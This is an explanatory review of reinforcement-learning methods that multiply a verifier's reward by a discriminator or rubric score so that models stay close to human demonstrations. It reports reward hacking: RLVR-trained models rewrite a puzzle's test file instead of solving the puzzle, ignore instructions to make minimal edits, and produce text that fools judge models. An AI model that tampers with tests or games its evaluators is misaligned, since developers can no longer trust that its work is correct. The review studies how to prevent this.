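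They describe correctness as the primary objective and resemblance to the demonstrations as secondary. That is true of a single output, since a wrong one earns no reward however human it looks. Over many outputs, however, the policy can give up some correctness for closer resemblance. In the example, a policy that passes 65% of the time with the human mixture earns more than one that passes 75% of the time with half its stories ominous. Developers who can't accept any loss of accuracy for the sake of style therefore can't rely on the product to prevent it.

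### Why the reward is a product

The simplest alternative is to add the two signals, so that an output earns 1 for passing the verifier and up to 1 more for looking human. How the signals are combined matters most when the policy can cheat the verifier. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with demonstrations by o4-mini, the model returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can pass by rewriting the test.

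Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.02 for a tampered test and 0.5 for an honest attempt, and passing scores 1 while failing scores 0. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, a policy that always cheats earns 1.02 and an honest policy with pass rate $p$ earns $p + 0.5$, so cheating earns more until the honest policy solves more than 52% of the puzzles. If the reward is their product, cheating earns 0.02 and honesty earns $0.5p$, so honesty earns more once the pass rate exceeds 4%. The sum also rewards failed attempts that look human, and the developer has to choose a weight for each score. The product needs no weights, but it fixes in advance how passing trades off against looking human.

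The product only works with a suitable scale for the discriminator's signal. Damani and colleagues compare four ways to turn its output $D$ into a factor. For each one, the table gives the reward for a correct output at three values of $D$:

| Factor | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 | Related divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$ | −2.20 | 0 | 4.60 | KL, policy first |
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.61 | One half of Jensen–Shannon |
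| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0.33 | 1 | 9.95 | Squared Hellinger |
| $D$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Vincze–Le Cam |

With the first, a correct output that looks artificial receives −2.20 while a wrong one receives 0, so the policy could improve its reward by producing wrong outputs. The next two are never negative but have no upper limit. A single output with $D = 0.99$ would receive about seven or ten times as much reward as one with $D = 0.5$, depending on the option, and a few such outputs could dominate an update. VARL uses the plain probability because it is the only one of the four that is both always positive and bounded.

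### The feature map decides what the policy imitates

The discriminator can use any difference that it can see, including ones nobody cares about. If human stories are a little shorter than the policy's, length alone may be enough to tell them apart, and the policy will learn to write shorter stories instead of better ones. The feature map removes such shortcuts. It has a different form in each of the three tasks:

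| Task | What the discriminator sees |
|---|---|
| Bug fixing | The problem, the faulty program and the repaired program, without the reasoning |
| Stories | A model's description of the story under five headings |
| Countdown-Code | The solution and test files, without the reasoning |

For bug fixing, the discriminator sees the program before and after the repair but not the edit distance, so it has to learn that people change little. For stories, it sees descriptions of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, each at most three sentences long, written by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories instead, it came to rely heavily on story length.

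The affinity can reach 1/2 even if the policy's stories are full of phrases that no person would write, as long as the descriptions leave those phrases out. A three-sentence summary of style will probably show that a story is overwritten, but it may not show that the same simile appears in every fifth story. The descriptions also depend on what another language model, Gemini, detects, and they include judgements of quality, such as whether the plot has holes. The discriminator therefore compares Gemini's descriptions of the stories, which may be poor at capturing what makes prose sound human to a reader.

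The discriminator never receives a reasoning trace. The story model doesn't write one, and the feature map removes it in the other two tasks. The human bug fixes don't include written reasoning, so a discriminator given the policy's traces could identify the policy's outputs just by checking for a trace. Like ordinary RLVR, VARL can therefore reward a good repair that follows an unreadable trace. A developer who wanted to use VARL against drift in reasoning would need demonstrations that include people's written reasoning.

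*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2026), which Damani and colleagues consider the closest method to theirs, combines a reward for correct answers with a discriminator applied to the reasoning steps. The discriminator rewards steps for being sound, not for resembling human ones.

### How training becomes unstable

The formula for the affinity assumes that the discriminator is always optimal for the current policy. In practice both models keep changing, so the policy learns from a discriminator that is slightly out of date.

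In the ominous example, the discriminator outputs 0.167 for ominous stories and 0.643 for the rest. If it stopped learning, the best response would be to write no ominous stories, because every other story gets a higher reward. Once the discriminator caught up, it would output 1 for ominous stories and 0.47 for the rest, and the best response would be to write only ominous stories. Small updates to both models should let the share of ominous stories settle near the human share, but large updates can keep it swinging from one extreme to the other. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a similar failure, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it may produce nearly the same output from different random inputs.

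A discriminator that learns too fast also leaves the policy with almost nothing to learn from, even about correctness. If it recognises every attempt as the policy's and outputs 0.01 for each, a correct attempt earns 0.01 and a wrong one earns 0. In a group where half the attempts are correct, the advantages are then only ±0.005, compared with ±0.25 when the discriminator is unsure and outputs 0.5.

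Damani and colleagues take several precautions:

- The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, so that the policy doesn't learn from arbitrary scores.
- Afterwards it trains only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.
- Half of the policy's outputs in its training data are recent, and the other half are a random sample of all the correct ones so far, so that it doesn't forget the policy's old habits.

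Keeping old outputs can make the policy undershoot the human rate. Suppose the policy already matches the human rate of 10% ominous stories, but the older half of its data still contains 50%. The discriminator then trains on policy data that is 30% ominous and outputs 0.25 for ominous stories and 0.56 for others, which rewards the policy for writing fewer ominous stories than people do. The effect fades as newer stories fill the sample. For stories, the researchers also kept a weak KL penalty because the Llama model did not train stably without one. They acknowledge that these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

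### Learning without a verifier

Many tasks have no verifier, so the discriminator has to supply the whole reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents a version of this called RARO, in which one language model is both the policy and the critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic is given that answer and an expert's, but not the policy's reasoning. It reasons about which answer is the expert's, then picks one or declares a tie.

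Showing both answers helps when the policy gets close to the expert. A critic given only one good answer can then only guess whether it came from the expert or the policy, so the reward jumps between 1 and 0 at random. The tie option removes much of this noise. On the mathematical tasks, the critic receives 1 for identifying the expert and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie gives it a higher expected reward whenever its chance of identifying the expert is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. VARL avoids the same noise by using the discriminator's probability as the reward instead of a label sampled from it.

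Cai and colleagues tested RARO on a puzzle in which four numbers have to make 24, on general mathematics problems, and on writing poems to a given description:

| Task and model size | Source of the demonstrations | SFT | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, 1.5B | GPT-5 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7B | Reference answers without reasoning | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7B (wins against the human poem) | About 40,000 published poems | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

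The critic seems to have worked partly as a verifier. When two answers to a mathematics problem differ, it can identify the expert's by working out which is right. This explains how imitation could raise accuracy so much, but these two tasks reveal little about natural language. Only the poetry task used human writing, and GPT-5 judged the model's poems on literary quality and fit to the description. Nobody tested whether readers could tell the model's poems from human ones, or whether they were as varied. Model judges can also favour model prose, as Li and colleagues found with scientific papers, so RARO's 25% win rate may be too high.

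RARO was prone to the same instability as VARL. When Cai and colleagues removed the store of past answers, the policy cycled through a few tricks that fooled the critic. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and it eventually output a tie every time. With the store, training was stable on the mathematical tasks, but the rewards for poems still oscillated. Each step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of RLVR. RARO also needed more steps on the number puzzle, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its rewards can improve the policy.

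There is little reason to give up a reliable verifier if one exists. In RARO, the critic has to judge both whether an answer is right and whether it looks like the expert's, and the reward doesn't show which of these the policy got wrong. In VARL, a verifier checks correctness, so the discriminator only has to learn whether an answer looks like the expert's.

### Matching fixed features

A method can also compare outputs with demonstrations without training a second model. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, use a frozen copy of the starting model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, taken from three of its internal layers. Training then brings the average list for the policy's texts closer to that for the reference texts. An attempt $\hat{y}$ earns

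$$r(\hat{y}) = 2\,\phi(\hat{y})\cdot\phi(y^*) - 2\,\phi(\hat{y})\cdot\bar{\phi}$$

where $y^*$ is the reference text and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average over the policy's other attempts. The dot product is large when two lists are similar, so an attempt gains by resembling the reference and loses by resembling the other attempts.

In the ominous example, let the list for an ominous story be $(1, 0)$ and for any other story $(0, 1)$. The human average is $(0.1, 0.9)$ and the policy's is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Over many references, an ominous story earns $2(0.1 - 0.5) = -0.8$ on average and any other story earns $+0.8$. When the policy's shares match the human ones, both earn 0. The pressure is the same kind as in VARL, but nothing has to be retrained as the policy changes.

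But matching averages can miss large differences. If length were the only feature, a policy that always wrote 1,000 words would match people who write 500 words half of the time and 1,500 the other half. A discriminator would detect the difference immediately. Ho and Ermon found that an older form of feature matching did badly on some of their control tasks, and explained that such methods fail without very carefully designed features. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesize that feature lists as long as theirs capture nearly everything relevant. Damani and colleagues object that fixed features can't adapt to new habits of the policy, but their own feature map is also fixed, and only the comparison adapts.

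Jelassi and colleagues report that feature matching is more accurate than SFT on programming and translation, and about as accurate as RLVR. They also measured the average SFT loss on held-out reference texts, which falls as the model gets closer to those texts. RLVR raised this loss considerably above its level before training, while feature matching brought it below the level reached by SFT. This is direct evidence that RLVR can move a model away from its reference texts and that comparing features can prevent it. Some of the improvement may come from an optional SFT term in the feature-matching loss.

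These experiments used no verifier, and the reward would need changing before it could be multiplied by a verifier's score. Otherwise, a correct ominous story would earn −0.8 while a wrong story earned 0, so the policy could again earn more by failing.

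## What adversarial training restored and what it cost in tests

VARL multiplies a verifier's verdict by a discriminator's estimate that the output came from the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues tested it on three tasks and compared it with SFT, with plain RLVR and with training on the discriminator's output alone:

| | Bug fixing | Stories | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
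| Demonstrations | 22,000 human repairs | 25,000 human stories | Solutions by o4-mini for 15,000 puzzles |
| What counts as success in training | Passing unit tests | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite prefers the story to a human one | Passing a test file that the model can change |
| Final test | 500 programs | 200 prompts, judged by GPT-5.5 | 800 puzzles, checked with the original test file |
| Score at the start | 50% correct | 2% wins | 20% correct |
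| Score with VARL | 65% correct | 22% wins | 60% correct |
| RLVR in comparison | Similar accuracy, large rewrites | Slightly more wins, less variety | Almost always cheats |

Only the bug-fixing experiment combined human demonstrations with an objective verifier. A language model judged the stories, and another wrote the puzzle demonstrations. The runs were also short. Each went through its training prompts once, at 128 prompts per step, or about 172 steps for bug fixing, 195 for stories and 117 for the puzzles. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so we don't know from these experiments whether VARL keeps working over a long run.

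### Bug fixing

With 500 test programs, chance can move a score of 65% by about four points in either direction. The margin is probably slightly wider here because some of the programs are attempts at the same competition problem, but a gain of 15 points is still well outside it.

RLVR reached about the same accuracy as VARL but usually rewrote the program from scratch. The prompt had told every model to correct the faulty code instead of rewriting it, so the instruction evidently had little effect when the reward depended only on unit tests. VARL's edits closely matched the human repairs in size. SFT and the discriminator-only version also made small edits, but their accuracy barely improved.

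One published example is a short Python program with two faults. It assigns the result of `sort()` to a variable, although `sort()` returns nothing, and it writes powers with `^` instead of `**`. The SFT model corrected the powers but left the sorting line, so the program still crashes. The VARL model corrected both faults and changed nothing else except some line breaks. The RLVR model replaced the whole program with a shorter function that adds up the differences between neighbouring numbers, which is the wrong calculation.

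The reasoning traces in this example are less impressive. The VARL model's trace includes the guess that there "might be an issue with sorting" or with the logic, but no mention of the powers that the model then corrects. The trace is readable English, but a programmer would learn very little about the repair from it. This is unsurprising because the traces were never part of the discriminator's input.

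Edit distance is also the only measure of style in this experiment, and Damani and colleagues report no ratings by programmers. They measured the distance from the faulty program to the repair, so a model can match the human distances while changing different lines than a person would. In the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they instead report a lower edit distance "to human fixes", which would be a stricter comparison.

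### Stories

The verifier in this task was Gemini's preference, so RLVR's ominous, overwritten stories may reflect that preference more than any general effect of verifiable rewards.

A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the finished models with a different prompt, to reduce the advantage of having learned to write what Gemini scores highly. VARL's stories won 22% of their comparisons with human stories. RLVR's won slightly more, but the difference could be chance, since the margin of error with 200 prompts is about six percentage points. RLVR's stories did at least as well as VARL's even though many were overwritten and GPT-5.5's prompt warned against rewarding length, elaborate vocabulary and heavy description.

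GPT-5.5 also classified 200 stories from each source by 15 features, such as tone, genre, tense and amount of dialogue. Another model wrote the list of features, and Damani and colleagues did not adjust it afterwards. RLVR's stories varied the least, as measured by entropy, and their mix of features was furthest from that of the human stories. VARL's stories stayed varied, and their mix was much closer to the human one.

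Small differences in these distances mean little because they may be due to chance. If people used ten tones equally often, two random samples of 200 human stories would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.12 on average. Several features, such as tone and plot, also overlap with the descriptions that the discriminator saw in training, and VARL was built to match people on these. Tense, narrator and amount of dialogue would better test whether the resemblance extends beyond them, but the averages combine all 15 features.

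The published stories show what these measures capture and miss. Each model wrote a story in which elves and dwarves were given a portal and humans built their own. In the SFT model's story, the hero takes a deep breath five times, his heart swells with joy three times, and somebody's eyes widen four times. The RLVR model wrote a solemn account of a doomed world that ends in a string of one-line paragraphs: "Now. Come. Let us walk into the fire." The VARL model wrote about a farmer who searches for his missing brother, with a clear plot and an ending.

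The VARL story is the easiest of the three to follow, but its details are still odd. The farmer makes saws out of stone and driftwood, and the bow has tiny gears that begin to whir. Most readers would notice these details immediately, but Gemini's short descriptions could easily omit them. Damani and colleagues report no test with human readers, so their evidence that the stories are more human-like consists of language models' labels and verdicts.

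### A puzzle with a test the model can change

With RLVR, the Countdown-Code model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and changed the test instead. With VARL, it solved 60% of the puzzles, nearly as many as a model trained with the original, unchangeable test. Given the numbers 2, 29 and 54 and the target 56, it tried eleven wrong combinations before it found (54/2) + 29.

Around step 30 of training with VARL, the model began to cheat more often by changing the tests, but the rate soon fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the policy, and the reward for it collapsed.

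This explains the fall, but not why the rate stayed so low. A tenth of o4-mini's demonstrations cheat too, so an ideal discriminator would give cheating a high score whenever the policy did it less often than that. Suppose that honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and that cheating always passes. The two then earn the same if 21% of the accepted outputs are cheats:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.21} \approx 0.32, \qquad 0.6\cdot\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.79} \approx 0.32$$

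Below 21%, cheating pays better than honesty. The measured rate in VARL was only about 1%.

The stored sample of old outputs still contained cheats from around step 30, so the discriminator continued to treat cheating as typical of the policy. This may be one reason the cheating rate stayed low. Another possible reason is that a policy that rarely cheats has few chances to be rewarded for it, even if cheating would again increase its reward. Or o4-mini's cheats may look different from the policy's. The first two explanations depend on how the training happened to go, so the low rate might not last in a much longer run.

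The puzzle is also an easy case for a discriminator. The prompt contains the original test file, so the discriminator can detect cheating just by comparing the two versions. A trick hidden in a long program that doesn't change the tests would be much harder to detect. A developer who knew about the puzzle's flaw could run the original test file. Damani and colleagues use the puzzle as a stand-in for flaws that developers don't know about, and they do not claim that VARL will always prevent reward hacking.

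### Why a KL penalty did not help

The usual alternative to VARL is to fine-tune on demonstrations and then run RLVR with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues tried penalty strengths $\beta$ of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 on the stories and the puzzles. For this comparison, VARL also used a penalty of 0.001.

On the puzzles, the penalty made almost no difference. The model cheated in more than 96% of cases at all three strengths, compared with 1% for VARL. On the stories, a stronger penalty brought the text somewhat closer to human writing but reduced the gain in win rate. Even at 0.01, the stories were less human-like than VARL's.

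Damani and colleagues argue that this happens because the penalty applies to individual tokens, while cheating and style are properties of the whole output. A cheating response can look very similar to an honest one token by token, with the same two files and mostly the same code. The penalty is high only where the response departs from what the fine-tuned model would write, and after the first changed line of the test, the rest may be quite predictable.

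This is slightly misleading, because the token penalties add up to a penalty on the whole text. But the total can be very small compared with the reward. If the fine-tuned model cheats in 1% of its attempts, a policy that always cheats in the same way has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.046, while cheating raises the reward from about 0.2 to 1. The penalty would have to be about 17 times as strong to cancel the gain.

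The same calculation works for tone. Suppose that the fine-tuned model writes ominous stories 10% of the time and the policy does so 50% of the time, with no other change. The divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51$$

At $\beta = 0.01$, an increase of half a percentage point in the win rate would make up for this shift in tone. Under VARL, the increase would have to be about ten times as large, since a policy that wins 22% of the time with the human mixture of tones would need to win about 27% of the time with the ominous one to get the same reward.

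A KL penalty well above 0.01 might have prevented more of the cheating and kept the stories closer to human ones, but it would also have made it harder for the model to improve. The experiment shows only that the tested penalties were too weak.

### What happens with other rewards

The discriminator-only version tests whether imitation would have been enough. On the stories, it stayed close to the human proportions and its win rate rose slightly. On the puzzles, it rarely cheated but solved few more than before. Its bug-fixing accuracy did not improve, so the discriminator evidently had not learned to recognise working code.

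RARO raised accuracy on mathematics without a verifier, but its critic writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. VARL's discriminator outputs a probability immediately, which may be enough to recognise a small edit but not to find a bug.

Training on imitation alone can also produce unnatural language. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes training with a reward of 1 whenever a language model judge classified a response as more likely to be human than machine-made. The reward kept rising, but the policy was producing strange text that the judge misclassified as human. VARL's discriminator keeps learning during training, so such text should soon stop earning a high reward.

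Damani and colleagues also tested adding the two signals instead of multiplying them. This made little difference in bug fixing. They suggest that the discriminator gave partial credit for every small edit, which was compatible with the aim of passing the tests. Adding the signals worked much worse on the puzzles, because cheating still earned the full reward for passing.

When the discriminator read full stories and relied on their length, the policy's stories kept swinging between longer and shorter, and they won less often. Gemini's descriptions made training more stable, but each successful story needed one in addition to a verdict, and the policy wrote about 200,000 stories during training, eight for each prompt. VARL also has to train a discriminator as large as the policy.

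### Learned marking criteria

Li and colleagues used human writing in a similar way, but with written marking criteria as the discriminator. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), builds on the prompt they had revised until its rubrics scored expert sections higher than model-written ones.

For each training example, a model reads the paper without the missing section and uses this prompt to write four to six weighted criteria. A large Qwen model then scores each attempt from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and the weighted average becomes the reward. Li and colleagues used GRPO with 16 attempts per example to train Qwen3.5-27B on these rewards. Without a target length, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the human ones, so Li and colleagues provided one and lowered the scores of attempts that were much shorter or longer.

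After the first round of training, they revised the criteria again to find what still distinguished the trained model from human authors. They trained a second time on both sets, then developed a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 scored the results, with the human sections set to 10:

| Writer of the paper sections | First criteria | Second criteria | Third criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
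| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first criteria | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round made the model better than the human authors by the criteria it had trained on, but considerably worse by the second set. This is a mild version of what happened in *Echo-N1*. The model learned to satisfy one description of good writing and acquired new faults that the description didn't cover. The second round removed most of these faults.

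The third column is the fairest measure of convergence, because the model never trained on those criteria. The model's score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, which closes three quarters of the gap to the human authors. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 9.6 without this training. On the second set of criteria, however, eight of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested scored above 10, higher than the human authors. That set was designed to expose one model's faults, so it is a poor general test of whether writing is as good as an expert's.

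For stories, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the best other model, Claude Opus 5. But Li and colleagues ran only one round and tested with the criteria they had trained on. The results for paper sections show how much such a score can overstate a model's writing quality. In a smaller trial, they trained the model that writes the criteria and the model that writes the stories at the same time, much as VARL trains its two models. The story model scored 6.0 on the same fixed criteria, but this may be better evidence of real improvement because the model had not trained directly on those criteria.

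Wikipedia sections improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues think this is because the judge used in training was too weak. It estimated the gap between model-written and human-written Wikipedia sections at 1.1 points, compared with GPT-5.6's estimate of 2.6. But its estimate for stories was also only about half of GPT-5.6's, 2.2 points instead of 4.5, and training still worked well there. The model may also have lacked the necessary knowledge, since it received only the title and the heading of each Wikipedia section, and better criteria can't supply facts that it never learned.

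### Sentence length and punctuation

The criteria concern content and quality, so they leave much of the surface of the text free to change. Li and colleagues measured twelve simple features in the story continuations, which were about 300 words long. They then added a second reward, calculated by a short program, and trained another version of the model. The table shows some of the features:

| Feature | Human authors | Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | RL-XAR | RL-XAR with code-based reward |
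|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 12.6 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
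| Overall match on the twelve features | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Score by the learned criteria | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the criteria alone made the stories score much better but made their surface style less like human writing. The untrained model's sentences were too short and too similar in length. After training, they were far too long. The model wrote about eleven sentences in a passage where a human author wrote about eighteen, and it grouped them into half as many paragraphs.

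The code-based reward compares each feature with its value in the human passage that the model is trying to replace. A feature scores 1 if it is within one standard deviation of the human value, and its score falls steadily to a minimum at four standard deviations. As in VARL, the two signals are multiplied:

$$r = r_{\text{criteria}} \times \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12} s_f$$

where $s_f$ is the score for feature $f$. This brought sentence length, paragraphs and semicolons most of the way back to human levels without lowering the score by the learned criteria. A few lines of code thus corrected something that a very large judge model had missed.

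Other features hardly changed. The stories still had less than a third as many question and exclamation marks as human ones, and their vocabulary became very slightly less varied. The tolerance of one standard deviation may explain this. Human passages vary a lot in punctuation, so a passage with no question marks often falls within the tolerated range and receives full credit. If every passage is on the low side of the range, the average stays too low, but the reward doesn't penalize this. A discriminator could detect such a pattern across many stories.

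It is unclear how much these features matter to readers. In their blind comparison, Li and colleagues nearly always preferred the trained model's stories, although its sentences were twice as long and its surface features were less human overall. But they were choosing between two models, and a reader trying to pick out the human passage might well use sentence length as a clue.
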